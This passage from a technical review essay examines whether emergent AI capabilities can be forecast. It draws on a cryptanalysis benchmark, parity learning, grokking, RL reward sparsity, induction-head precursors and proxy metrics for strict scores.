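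Fluri and colleagues filled much of the gap with a benchmark of 191 real cryptographic schemes, most of them from NIST competitions. Researchers had already published practical attacks on 49 of these. Practical attacks on the other 142 were unknown or too slow for the main test, so the benchmark includes weakened versions at three levels of difficulty. A model has to write a program that defeats the scheme when the secret keys are fresh. Each task is scored all-or-nothing, but the benchmark as a whole has a graded scale because its tasks vary in difficulty.

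On the 49 schemes with known attacks, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none and Sonnet 4.5 broke nine. The next Sonnet model, 4.6, broke 34, and Claude Mythos 5 broke 42. In its failed attempts, Sonnet 4.5 had repeatedly named the right attack and the exact weakness but then failed to write working code, so the rise from nine to 34 was less sudden than it looks. Haiku 4.5 often didn't get as far as analysing the scheme. Giving credit for a correct diagnosis would have shown a large difference between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which the strict scores of zero and nine made look small.

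More time turned many near misses into successes. When Fluri and colleagues raised Mythos 5's limit from two hours to 16, it broke 47 of the 49. Among the 142 harder schemes, counting every version, 57 failures became successes, and in about 49 of those the two-hour run had already located the weakness. This is good evidence that near misses in code-breaking can help predict later success. Because models also located the right weakness in many tasks they never solved, the evidence would be stronger if it showed how much more often failures with a correct diagnosis later become successes than failures without one.

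A graded scale can still fail to measure progress toward the step that matters. In May 2026, after the tested models' reported training cutoffs, researchers published a new attack on the signature scheme AIMer. The attacker collects outputs made with the same secret key, and the task gets harder as the number allowed falls. Fluri and colleagues set limits of about 256, 150, 25, 15 and 11. Some models succeeded with as few as 25, all by elementary methods that need at least about 24. No model succeeded with 15 or 11, which require the published attack's central idea.

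The successes at a limit of 25 used a method that could not reach 15, so the fall in the limit from 256 to 25 did not indicate that success at 15 would come next. GLM-5.2 came closest to the published idea but failed at every limit. Its partial score was zero, although a cryptographer reading its work could see that it had identified the main obstacle.

By July 2026 the benchmark also gave a general warning that models could already find mathematical mistakes experts had overlooked. Models broke 14 of the 142 harder schemes at full strength. Twelve of those breaks exploited faulty code or gaps in the specification, but two came from design flaws that were new to the researchers. However, success became much rarer as the schemes approached full strength, and nothing in the scores pointed to a particular deployed system five months later.

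### How far the analogy holds

Cryptography supports a narrow version of the claim that measures of partial progress are uninformative. Counting the correct bits in a guessed key is useless, and no accepted metric shows how close anyone is to a new idea. But much of the work in breaking a cipher is finding a known type of weakness, writing the code and paying for the computing. For that work, cost estimates and records of failed attempts can show who is close.

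Graded measures also help people prepare for an idea they can't predict, because they show how much security a system could lose and still be safe. A loss of 26 bits brought HAWK-256 within reach of an ordinary attack, while the same loss would leave a 128-bit system with 102 bits, which is still far too many possibilities to search. But extra margin doesn't help against a complete break. SIKE, another candidate for a post-quantum standard, reached the fourth round of NIST's review before researchers found an attack that broke it in an hour on a laptop.

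## Progress inside a network before its scores move

HAWK's security figures did not show that a better attack was being developed. Researchers training a neural network can see more, because they can read every parameter at every step. In some networks, the parameters move steadily towards a solution while loss and accuracy stay flat. Researchers could use this hidden progress to anticipate a sudden gain if they knew what to measure.

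Sparse parity is the clearest example, because a partly correct guess scores no better than a completely wrong one. Barak and colleagues worked out how ordinary networks learn small parities anyway.

### The plateau in parity learning

The researchers trained networks on parities with 2, 3 or 4 hidden positions among 10, 20 or 30 bits. Every training step used new random examples, so the networks had nothing to memorize. They tested 15 main network designs, from single units to two-layer networks with 1,000 units, with batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination, at least one learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 attempts. Transformers also learned, though less reliably with small batches.

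In most designs, accuracy stayed close to 50% for a long time and then rose quickly to 100%. But in some wide networks with an unusual type of unit, the error fell steadily from the start, so the task itself does not make a plateau inevitable.

Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject random search as an explanation for the plateau. In a random search, training would move the weights around aimlessly until they happened to reach the answer. The plateau would then contain no progress, and no measurement could show that it was about to end.

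The strongest evidence of progress before the scores move is that when Barak and colleagues trained a network a million times, no run finished much earlier than was typical. A random search would sometimes finish early. With three hidden positions among 30 bits, there are 4,060 possible sets, so a search that tried one set at random per step would succeed within 100 steps about 2.4% of the time, or 24,000 times in a million runs.

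The time to success also depended on k, the number of hidden positions, although nothing in the networks' design favoured small sets. It could vary widely between runs with different starting weights, but was similar for runs with the same starting weights, even if they saw different examples.

Finally, a wider network should speed up a random search, because each unit could search separately. In tests on 30 to 50 bits, Barak and colleagues widened the network to up to 3 million units, but training time stopped falling beyond a certain width.

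### How training finds the hidden positions

A single unit adds up its input bits, each multiplied by a weight, and is active if the total is positive. If every weight starts at 1 and the number of bits is odd, the unit is initially active whenever more bits are +1 than −1.

How hard training pushes on a bit's weight depends on the average of the label times that bit, counting only the examples on which the unit is active. The label is the product of the k hidden bits. If the bit is one of them, it appears twice and cancels, leaving a product of k − 1 bits. If it isn't, the result is a product of k + 1 bits. When k is even, both products are slightly correlated with which sign is in the majority, and the correlation is weaker for the larger product. Training therefore pushes a little harder on the weights of the hidden positions. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap, after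 the branch of mathematics that describes it. (When k is odd, the unit also needs a constant added to its total, or both correlations are zero.)

With 51 bits and four hidden positions, the average push per example is about 0.00115 on a hidden position's weight and 0.00007 on any other. Each example contributes +1, −1 or 0, so random noise is much larger than the difference at first. If the weights stay close to their starting values, the total push grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. After 10,000 examples, the total push on a hidden position is about 11 and the noise is typically about 71. After 10 million, the push is about 11,000 and the noise about 2,200.

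One such unit can't compute a parity by itself. Barak and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can learn a full solution from this faint signal, but their proof requires special starting weights and very large batches. It doesn't cover the many networks in their experiments that succeeded with more ordinary starting weights and one example per step.

Accuracy stays flat because the answer depends on all the hidden positions at once. Barak and colleagues showed this by analysing a simplified network that divides the bits into k groups, with one hidden position in each. The network calculates a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the sums together. On average, training changes each hidden position's weight in proportion to the product of the other hidden positions' weights, so these weights grow faster and faster. The average change to every other weight is zero.

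The table applies their equations to three groups of 100 bits, with every weight starting at 1.

| Share of the time to a solution | Weight on each hidden position | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.03% |
| 50% | 2 | 50.2% |
| 80% | 5 | 53% |
| 90% | 10 | 66% |
| 95% | 20 | 94% |
| 98% | 50 | 100% |

Halfway through, the important weights have doubled, but a tester would need about 250,000 examples to distinguish the network's accuracy from guessing. Barak and colleagues proved that as the input gets longer, a network of this kind spends nearly all of its training time with an error of at least 49%.

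Networks that were actually trained also showed hidden progress. The weights on the hidden positions grew throughout the plateau, and the loss began to fall only once those weights were larger than all the others. Tracking them requires knowing the hidden positions, but another measure, the largest change in any weight since training began, does not. It rose visibly during the plateau, and faster than it would from random noise alone, so it can show that a network is learning something, though not what.

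These results come from small problems. With more bits, training times grew faster than the small cases had suggested. Nobody knows how many abilities of large language models develop in a similar way.

### Grokking and attention patterns

Hidden progress also occurs in grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022. A network first memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones, then much later begins to get the new ones right. Barak and colleagues produced the same effect with parity by limiting the number of training examples.

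In 2023, Nanda and colleagues examined a small transformer that had grokked modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. The network represented numbers as waves with a few frequencies, which the researchers used to define two progress measures. Restricted loss is calculated from only the parts of the output at those frequencies, and it falls as the general method forms. Excluded loss is calculated without those parts, and it rises as the network discards its memorized answers.

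*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) applied these measures to 29 transformers that grokked addition modulo 97 (the remainder after dividing a sum by 97). They all memorized their training examples within 250 steps, but took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% accuracy on new problems. Restricted loss was halfway through its fall about 2,000 steps before that point. However, accuracy on new problems already averaged 16% a thousand steps earlier, compared with about 1% for guessing, so ordinary test accuracy would also have given a warning.

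Two more general measures were less useful. The first, how closely the network's weights resemble single waves, rose before grokking in nearly every successful run, but it also rose in all seven transformers that memorized the examples and never grokked. The second, the number of independent directions a weight matrix uses, fell fastest about 900 steps after the network reached 95% accuracy, too late for a warning.

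*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026) examines an abrupt gain in the Pythia language models' ability to complete a repeated string of numbers. In a model with 410 million parameters, the probability of the right token stayed near zero for most of training and then rose quickly to about 0.6. Strict scoring can't explain this jump, because probability is a smooth score.

The jump coincided with changes in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a transformer uses. Copying the attention patterns of just two heads from a later version of the model into an earlier one produced most of the improvement. In artificial tasks where the right pattern was known, steering the network's attention towards it removed the plateau almost entirely, so the network had apparently been stuck because it had not learned which tokens to use.

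This explains the jump but doesn't predict it, because the heads changed at about the same time as the score, and finding the important heads required a later version of the model that already had the ability. The saved versions were 1,000 steps apart, so the experiment could have missed an earlier, shorter change.

### All-or-nothing rewards

In reinforcement learning, a strict score can cause a jump by slowing the learning itself. Developers use it to improve language models at mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

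GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, compares each answer's reward with the average reward for the same problem. If 2 of 16 answers pass, the average is 0.125, so training makes the two successes more likely and the 14 failures less likely. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

A typical setup might use 48 problems per step with 16 answers each, or 768 answers per step. At a pass rate of one in 1,000, about half of the steps would include at least one success. At one in a million, a whole run of 1,000 steps would have only about an even chance of including any.

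The training signal is also weak when successes are merely rare. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all succeed. Raising the reliability of each step from 50% to 51% adds only 0.02 percentage points to the pass rate, while raising it from 90% to 91% adds 4 points. A model that learns from the pass rate will therefore tend to improve slowly while it is poor at the task and quickly once it is fairly good. Scoring the steps separately would still show this speed-up, because the model's reliability on each step would itself be rising faster than before.

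In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that it always fails at first. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes simulations of bouncing balls, competitive programming, database queries and formal proofs. It also has 14 families of puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for these puzzles, so models could not have seen the solutions before.

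In the puzzle family that Sun and colleagues studied most closely, a program must accept a robot if its tape contains a particular sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles. Those 12,800 failures are still consistent with an average pass rate of up to about one in 4,000. But the model made no progress when the researchers trained it with an all-or-nothing reward.

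The researchers got training started by giving partial credit for each test case a program passed. This score improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with almost no programs passing every test. When they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the model had just enough successes to learn from. Its pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved every test puzzle. They saw similar jumps in a 14-billion-parameter model and in the bouncing-ball tasks.

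The model may have been improving during the apparent plateau. A rise in its success rate from 0.01% to 0.9% is a ninetyfold improvement, but both figures look like zero on a graph that runs to 100%. With 768 answers per step, it would mean going from one success every 13 steps to about seven per step, and anyone running the training could count those successes. Sun and colleagues say that the model suddenly discovers the key strategy, but they base this on its scores, which can't rule out gradual improvement beforehand.

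Partial credit did not work on PREPEND, a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles. The partial score rose a little and levelled off, but no program passed every test. An improving partial score was therefore not enough to show that the model would solve a family, and even a few complete successes would have been a better sign.

Practice on other puzzles could also get training started on the colour-sequence puzzles, but only if the other puzzles were similar enough. Practice at recognizing patterns in the tape led to near-complete success, but practice on puzzles of similar difficulty that treat the colours as binary digits did not.

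### How easier tasks help with harder ones

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how easier problems help with harder ones in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the paper's tasks, the model receives a starting state and a list of operations to carry out in order, and it gets a reward only if the final state is right. The model can already carry out a single operation, but has to learn to find the next one on the list.

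Let Δ be the probability the model gives to the correct next state, minus the probability it gives to an unrelated one. For a task with L operations, the theory gives approximately

success rate ≈ Δ^L

training signal ∝ Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

The signal is tiny when the model nearly always fails, and becomes small again as the model masters the task. The table compares tasks of 5 and 45 operations using the same Δ for both, although in the theory Δ is lower on longer tasks because the model has more operations to choose from.

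| Δ | Success, 5 operations | Signal, 5 operations | Success, 45 operations | Signal, 45 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 33% | 0.066 | 0.004% | 0.000009 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.059 | 0.9% | 0.0009 |
| 0.98 | 90% | 0.018 | 40% | 0.008 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.010 | 64% | 0.006 |

At Δ = 0.8, a model trained only on the long tasks would have almost nothing to learn from. Adding short tasks to the training provides a signal thousands of times stronger, and these tasks teach the same skill of finding the next operation. Training on them keeps improving this skill even after the model's success rate on them is nearly perfect. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, because the model moves from easy tasks to hard ones without anyone putting them in order.

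Progress is smooth if each task length is only a few times the previous one, because the longer tasks begin to provide a useful signal before the signal from the shorter ones fades. If the gap is much larger, the signal from the shorter tasks fades first, and the model plateaus for a long time before suddenly improving on the longer tasks.

Huang and colleagues tested this on multiplication with Qwen models. A model with 1.5 billion parameters passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps when trained only on three-digit or four-digit numbers, but stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps when trained only on five-digit numbers. When they trained on a mixture of lengths with small gaps between them, accuracy on each length improved soon after the one before. With larger gaps, accuracy had long plateaus and stayed at zero on the longest numbers throughout. The experiment therefore confirmed the delay, but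 can't show whether accuracy on the longest numbers would eventually have improved suddenly.

Precise tests on shorter versions of such tasks can show progress that doesn't appear on the longest version. If Δ, the probability of getting each operation right, rises from 0.99 to 0.999, success on five operations goes from 95% to 99.5%, which looks like a minor gain, while success on 500 operations goes from under 1% to about 61%.

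The theory covers only a one-layer transformer and tasks that differ in length. A hard mathematics problem may need an idea that can't be learned from easier problems, and success on the easier ones would then not help predict when a model will solve the hard one.

### A forecast for each training run

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used hidden progress to predict when individual networks would become capable of induction, a form of copying from context. If a text mentions "Harbour Street" and later repeats "Harbour", a model capable of induction predicts "Street".

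Transformers typically complete a repeated phrase, such as "Harbour Street", with two attention heads in different layers. The earlier one, the previous-token head, adds information to each token about the token before it, so "Street" is linked to "Harbour". When "Harbour" appears again, the later head uses that link to find "Street" and copy it. The copying can't work until the previous-token head has formed, so that head is a natural precursor to watch for.

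Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, identical except for their random seeds, on an artificial language with repeated passages. Howe treated a score above 0.10 for the previous-token head as the warning sign for the ability to use repetition. The ability counted as present once repetition lowered the loss by at least 2 nats. A drop of 2 nats makes the correct token about seven times as probable.

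The networks gained the ability after 5,650 to 7,400 steps, in almost the same order as their alarms had gone off (rank correlation 0.977). The median alarm came 975 steps before the ability appeared, about 15% of the training up to that point. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, by which time the change was already under way.

From 15 of the runs, Howe calculated that the ability should appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. This was correct for all 15 of the other runs. Howe then tested the rule, without changing it, on new networks. It was correct for 10 out of 10 when the networks were wider and the text had less repetition, and for 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language.

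But the fixed delay depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs with various settings, Howe found a more general pattern:

time of the ability ≈ 1.19 × time of the precursor

Howe had found this rule after seeing the results, so it needed a new test. The rule predicted that the ability would take 1.11 to 1.36 times as long to appear as the precursor. In five new networks trained with a different learning rate, it took 1.16 to 1.23 times as long.

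The last test is encouraging but small. A range that contained the correct step only 55% of the time would still pass it once in 20 tries. The range is also wide compared with the warning the precursor gives. If the precursor appears at step 5,000, the best estimate for the ability is step 5,950, but the range runs from step 5,550 to step 6,800.

Howe also checked for false alarms, using networks that could not gain the ability because they had only one layer or because their training text had no repetition. None of these networks set off the alarm. Howe then designed a language in which the previous token is useful for a reason other than copying. All ten networks that trained on a version of this language without repetition developed the precursor and set off the alarm, but none learned to copy.

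To fix this, Howe required early signs of copying in the network's behaviour as well as the precursor. The combined rule gave no false alarms in the new language and a median warning of 1,900 steps in the networks that did gain the ability. Across all 33 networks that could not learn to copy, it gave no false alarms, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

Larger public models offer some support, since the precursor appeared before the ability in seven sets of saved versions from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 families. In OLMo-2, the precursor was present after 1 billion training tokens, when the ability was still absent. But the next version Howe cites comes after 21 billion tokens, which leaves too large a gap to test a precise forecast. The five Pythia sets all gained the ability at about the same point in training, so they can't show whether the method predicts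 differences between runs.

Howe's study is good evidence that such forecasts are possible, but only for one well-understood ability in small models. Howe ran the forecasting tests alone, so they would be more convincing if other researchers repeated them. It is also still unclear why the precursor appears about 84% of the way to the ability.

### Abilities with an unknown mechanism

Most of these measures required knowing how the finished network works. Barak and colleagues knew which positions were hidden, and Nanda and colleagues found the right frequencies by studying a network that had already grokked. Howe could watch for the previous-token head because earlier researchers had worked out how induction develops.

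Without that knowledge, it is hard to choose what to watch. Thousands of quantities inside a network change during training, and many would change whether or not an ability was about to appear. In a separate set of grokking experiments, Howe tested a measure that needed no labels or knowledge of the answer. It first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a follow-up test it gave false alarms and turned out to detect mainly the changes Howe had made to the training method.

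A measure that works can fail when developers change how they train. In the same experiments, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median of 10,400 steps' warning with few false alarms. It failed when Howe altered the training in ways that broke the usual link between the size of the weights and grokking. Forecasts held up better when Howe built them around a known mechanism.

An ability that no model has yet shown is even harder to predict. Researchers have no finished network to examine and no earlier runs from which to estimate the delay. They also can't easily check for false alarms, because a company that trains one very large model is unlikely to deliberately train others of the same size that lack the ability.

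Researchers could look for a simpler form of the ability in small models, or watch for components they expect it to need. But a component may form for some other reason, as the previous-token head did in Howe's second language. Larger models may also use a method that researchers have not seen, and a monitor built for the known method could then fail to detect the ability as it develops. Mehendale and Chopra cite earlier work in which networks learned different methods even for modular arithmetic.

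## How well continuous proxies predict strict scores

Researchers usually need to know how a network performs a task before they can use a measure taken from inside it. Proxies built from a model's answers and probabilities don't require this knowledge, and several groups have used them to make real forecasts. Those forecasts test the fourth premise of the measurement argument, that people can predict what changes smoothly.

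### What a useful proxy must do

A smooth proxy is only useful for prediction if it meets three conditions:

1. It moves before the strict score does.
2. The same value of the proxy goes with about the same strict score in every model, including models nobody has trained yet.
3. It rarely moves when the strict score isn't going to follow.

Some measures move early but don't predict the strict score reliably. In Wei and colleagues' multiple-choice tasks, the loss on the correct option predicted accuracy poorly, and in the grokking networks, one measure of the weights gave false alarms.

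Even a good proxy can give a poor forecast of a strict score, because a small change in the proxy can mean a large change in the strict score. Suppose a developer predicts that the next model will get 90% of digits right, give or take 5 points. If errors are independent, its exact-match score could be anywhere from 20% to 60% on ten-digit sums, and from 0.03% to 8% on 50-digit sums. The developer may still predict well when models will reach a given strict score. If per-digit accuracy rises by about 5 points with each new model, that prediction will be off by no more than one model.

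### Measuring very small pass rates

The most direct proxy for a strict score is the same score measured over more attempts. With enough attempts, a tester can detect a pass rate that a short test would record as zero.

Failures also put a limit on how high the pass rate can be. If a model succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, it fails all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

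(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero successes in n tries therefore puts the pass rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The limit is about 15% after 20 failures, 3% after 100 and 0.003% after 100,000.

If the tries cover several tasks, the rule limits only the average pass rate. Twenty failures on each of ten tasks put that average below about 1.5%, but the model might still solve one of the ten 14% of the time. The limit also applies only to the conditions of the test, so a thousand failures with a badly worded prompt are weak evidence about how the model would do with a better one.

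Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, used repeated sampling to make forecasts. Their method, PassUntil, generates answers to a problem until r of them pass. If this takes K tries, the estimated pass rate is r/K. They set r at 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 tries. They sampled answers because a problem may have many correct ones, and a model can write the same answer in different tokens. For example, GPT-4 can produce "123" as one, two or three tokens.

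Stopping after only one or two successes makes the estimates too high on average, because lucky early successes count for a lot. If the true pass rate is 1 in 1,000, the average estimate is about 7 in 1,000 when the tester stops at the first success and about 2 in 1,000 when the tester stops at the second. This bias matters less for a forecast than for a single measurement, because it raises the estimates for both small and large models.

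Hu, Liu and colleagues trained two series of models, with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and predicted the largest model's pass rate from the smaller ones. For a model with N parameters, they assumed the pass rate follows exp(−cN^(−α)), which has the same shape as the exact-match formula. They fitted this curve either to the average over all problems or to each problem separately, partly using the loss on the hardest problems.

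| Task | Actual pass rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Programming, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates, second series | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Naming films from emoji, second series | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The paper's abstract highlights the top row, where the best forecast was wrong by 0.05% of the actual value. The other forecasts in the last column were wrong by 2% to 19%, so the 0.05% error was partly luck. All of these are still good forecasts, because the pass rates were so low that an ordinary test could easily record them as zero. But the largest model had only about 2.6 times the training compute of the next largest, and it failed at least 94% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show that anyone can predict a rise to frequent success.

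The formula did worse on eight other tasks, which test whether a model can pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, the pass rate accelerated relative to the formula's prediction. On the other three, at least one of the smallest models never succeeded within the limit of 100,000 tries.

Having many steps in a task can't explain this acceleration. Hu, Liu and colleagues proved that if each step follows the formula at its own rate, the chain's improvement slows down relative to the formula, because the easy steps improve first and the hardest step then limits the whole chain. They suggest that larger models may switch to a better method. In the following example, a model has two methods, each following the formula exactly, and always uses the better one.

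| Relative model size | Success with the old method | Success with the new method | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | almost 0% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 4.3% | 14% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 8.2% | 53% | 53% |

Someone with perfect measurements of the two smaller models would predict 4.3% and 8.2% for the larger ones. This explanation matches the results, but Hu, Liu and colleagues fitted it afterwards and did not use it to forecast anything.

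Repeated sampling works badly on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small improvements. It also gets expensive when each try is long. At $5 a try, 100,000 tries at a single task would cost $500,000.

### Prediction in two stages

A cheaper approach is to predict the loss first and then convert it to accuracy. The forecaster uses small models to work out how the loss falls with compute, and a second curve to work out what accuracy goes with each loss. The loss can be on general text or on the correct answers to the task. The second curve is often S-shaped:

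accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the loss, b is the accuracy from guessing, a is the most accuracy a model can gain above guessing, k is the steepness, and L₀ is the loss at which the model has made half of that gain.

The second stage is the weaker one if every available model still scores at chance. The table shows a four-option test where b is 25%, a is 65% and k is 15. Its two accuracy columns differ only in L₀.

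| Loss | Accuracy if L₀ is 1.0 | Accuracy if L₀ is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 25.2% | 25.0% |
| 1.3 | 25.7% | 25.2% |
| 1.0 | 57.5% | 36.9% |
| 0.9 | 78.1% | 57.5% |

Someone whose best model has a loss of 1.3 would need about 24,000 questions to tell these two curves apart, even if they knew a, b and k. Yet the curves differ by about 21 points at a loss of 1.0, and a perfect forecast of the loss would not help to choose between them.

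The probability of the correct answer is more closely related to the task than general loss is, but accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. A model that gives the right option 30% and a wrong one 40% gets the question wrong, while a model that gives the right option 20% and each of the others 15% gets it right.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted some of GPT-4's results from much smaller models. As Hu, Liu and colleagues point out, the company did not disclose its method and acknowledged that some abilities were still unpredictable.

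### How often the curves hold

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. Accuracy closely followed a straight line, after a standard transformation of the loss, on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it fell, changed direction, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

Small changes to the set-up, such as measuring loss on different text, also changed the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation, both groups of models followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on computer code, the C4 models seemed much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which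 group looked better.

They also compared ten tasks used in both Gadre and colleagues' study and a later one, and highlighted three on which the trends differed. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' study, which used fewer answer options, but followed a clean curve in the later study. BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, showed no trend in the later study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

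The 39% figure comes from one set of tasks and measures fit, not forecasting. Some of the other 28 tasks may be predictable with a curve of a different shape. Even where a line fits all the results, it might have been impossible to find from the small models alone.

One response is to let a neural network learn the shape of accuracy curves, so that researchers don't have to choose one in advance. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained such a predictor, NeuNeu, on 9,504 accuracy curves from 144 training runs, each tested on 66 tasks. Their team includes all three researchers from the 2025 study. NeuNeu receives a model's accuracy so far and the probabilities that the model assigns to 256,000 tokens of text.

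Given the first 20% of a new training run, NeuNeu predicted accuracy over the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves, even though the researchers gave the true future losses only to the S-shaped curves. NeuNeu's prediction ranges were also fairly well calibrated, since those meant to contain the result 80% of the time did so 77.6% of the time.

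Much of the useful information was in the earlier scores. On MMLU, NeuNeu's average error was 2.0 points, compared with 2.1 for a version given only past accuracy. The token probabilities helped more on HellaSwag, where they cut the error from 0.9 points to 0.5. A predictor that relies on past accuracy will have little information to use while a score is flat.

Average error is also a weak test of whether a method can predict jumps. Suppose a score stays at 25% for the first nine-tenths of the forecast period and then jumps to 65%. A constant forecast of 25% misses the jump, but its average error is only 4 points, not much worse than the average error for the S-shaped curves.

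### Fine-tuning smaller models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied the hardest case, in which every available model is still guessing. They found that fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on examples of the task, lets weaker models beat guessing. A fine-tuned model starts to do so at a higher pretraining loss than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt. With more fine-tuning examples, still weaker models beat guessing.

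They describe accuracy as flat down to a threshold loss E and rising in a straight line after it:

accuracy = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

B is the accuracy before the threshold, A is the slope and L is the pretraining loss. They fine-tune saved copies of small models on different amounts of data, D, and fit a second formula for how the threshold moves:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The forecast comes from extending this formula down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. The table shows a made-up case with k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.75, using natural logarithms.

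| Examples of the task | Loss at which accuracy starts to rise |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2.20 |
| 2,000 | 2.13 |
| 500 | 2.06 |
| 5, in a prompt | 1.83 (forecast) |

A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.0 could measure the top three rows but not the last one. The forecast depends on the formula still holding with a hundred times fewer examples than in any fine-tuning run.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks: MMLU, the GSM8K math problems, CommonsenseQA, and CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical. They used saved copies of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predicted threshold loss was within 0.1 of the true value on all four, and often much closer. In the best cases, they could forecast the threshold using models trained with only a quarter of the compute needed to reach it.

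An error of 0.1 can still matter. In the earlier example, the developer needs about 1.8 times as many parameters to lower the loss by that much, from 2.3 to 2.2.

The method does well on the first condition for a proxy, since fine-tuned models improve before ordinary ones. Its false-alarm rate is unknown because larger models had already succeeded at all four tasks tested. Fine-tuning might teach a weak model a task that larger models would never learn from ordinary training. It can also raise scores by teaching the model shallow patterns, such as which answers are common. Snell and colleagues added a term to their formula to allow for this.

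Fine-tuning also needs suitable data, often at least a few hundred examples. MMLU has no proper training set, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned on its test questions and evaluated on a separate set. A forecaster without enough examples could use easier tasks instead. Berti and colleagues describe efforts to find simple tasks whose results correlate with abilities that appear later.

### Post-training and expert solutions

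Forecasts from pretraining compute or loss also don't account for post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers now do a lot of it, and two models built from the same base can score very differently afterward, even though their pretraining compute and loss are the same. In Sun and colleagues' puzzle experiments, for example, a model went from complete failure to complete success with no additional pretraining.

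*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by loss on general web text and by accuracy on six hard tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The models came from six families and had six kinds of post-training. The two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order.

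As an alternative, they gave each model a written solution to a problem and measured how well it predicted each token from the ones before. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign a high probability to a good step. They took ten measurements at each token, such as whether the right token was among the model's top five guesses, and averaged each measurement across the tokens with eight different weightings, which produced 80 proxies.

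The weighting matters because most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, of which 50 are rare words or symbols. One model correctly predicts 900 of the common tokens and 10 of the rare ones, while another correctly predicts 880 and 30. Both get 910 right, but the second gets three times as many of the rare tokens right, and those may include the important steps. The single proxy that most often worked best for ranking the 18 models gave extra weight to rare tokens.

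A combination of all 80 proxies reached an average rank correlation of 0.81 on tests the researchers had not used to build it. In a second experiment, they used very small models to rank 25 collections of training text by how well a 1-billion-parameter model would do after training on each. One proxy put more than 85% of pairs in the right order, using about 1/100,000 of the larger model's training compute. Ranking the collections equally well by the small models' test scores took roughly 10,000 times as much compute as using the proxy.

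These results can help a company choose between models or training data, but a ranking doesn't show how well the best model will do or when a later one will succeed. Only the third experiment tested forecasts of accuracy. The researchers used the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, to predict its accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests after 1.4 million steps. The average error was 2.4 percentage points with their proxies, 5.9 with general loss and 5.5 with compute.

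But the proxies gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests. Patel and colleagues describe them as comparable on the others, but the gap was sometimes large. On one test of science questions, the proxy forecast was off by 4.9 points and the loss forecast by 0.1. The experiment also covered only one training run and fairly easy tests. Patel and colleagues did not forecast accuracy on hard reasoning tests or study tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

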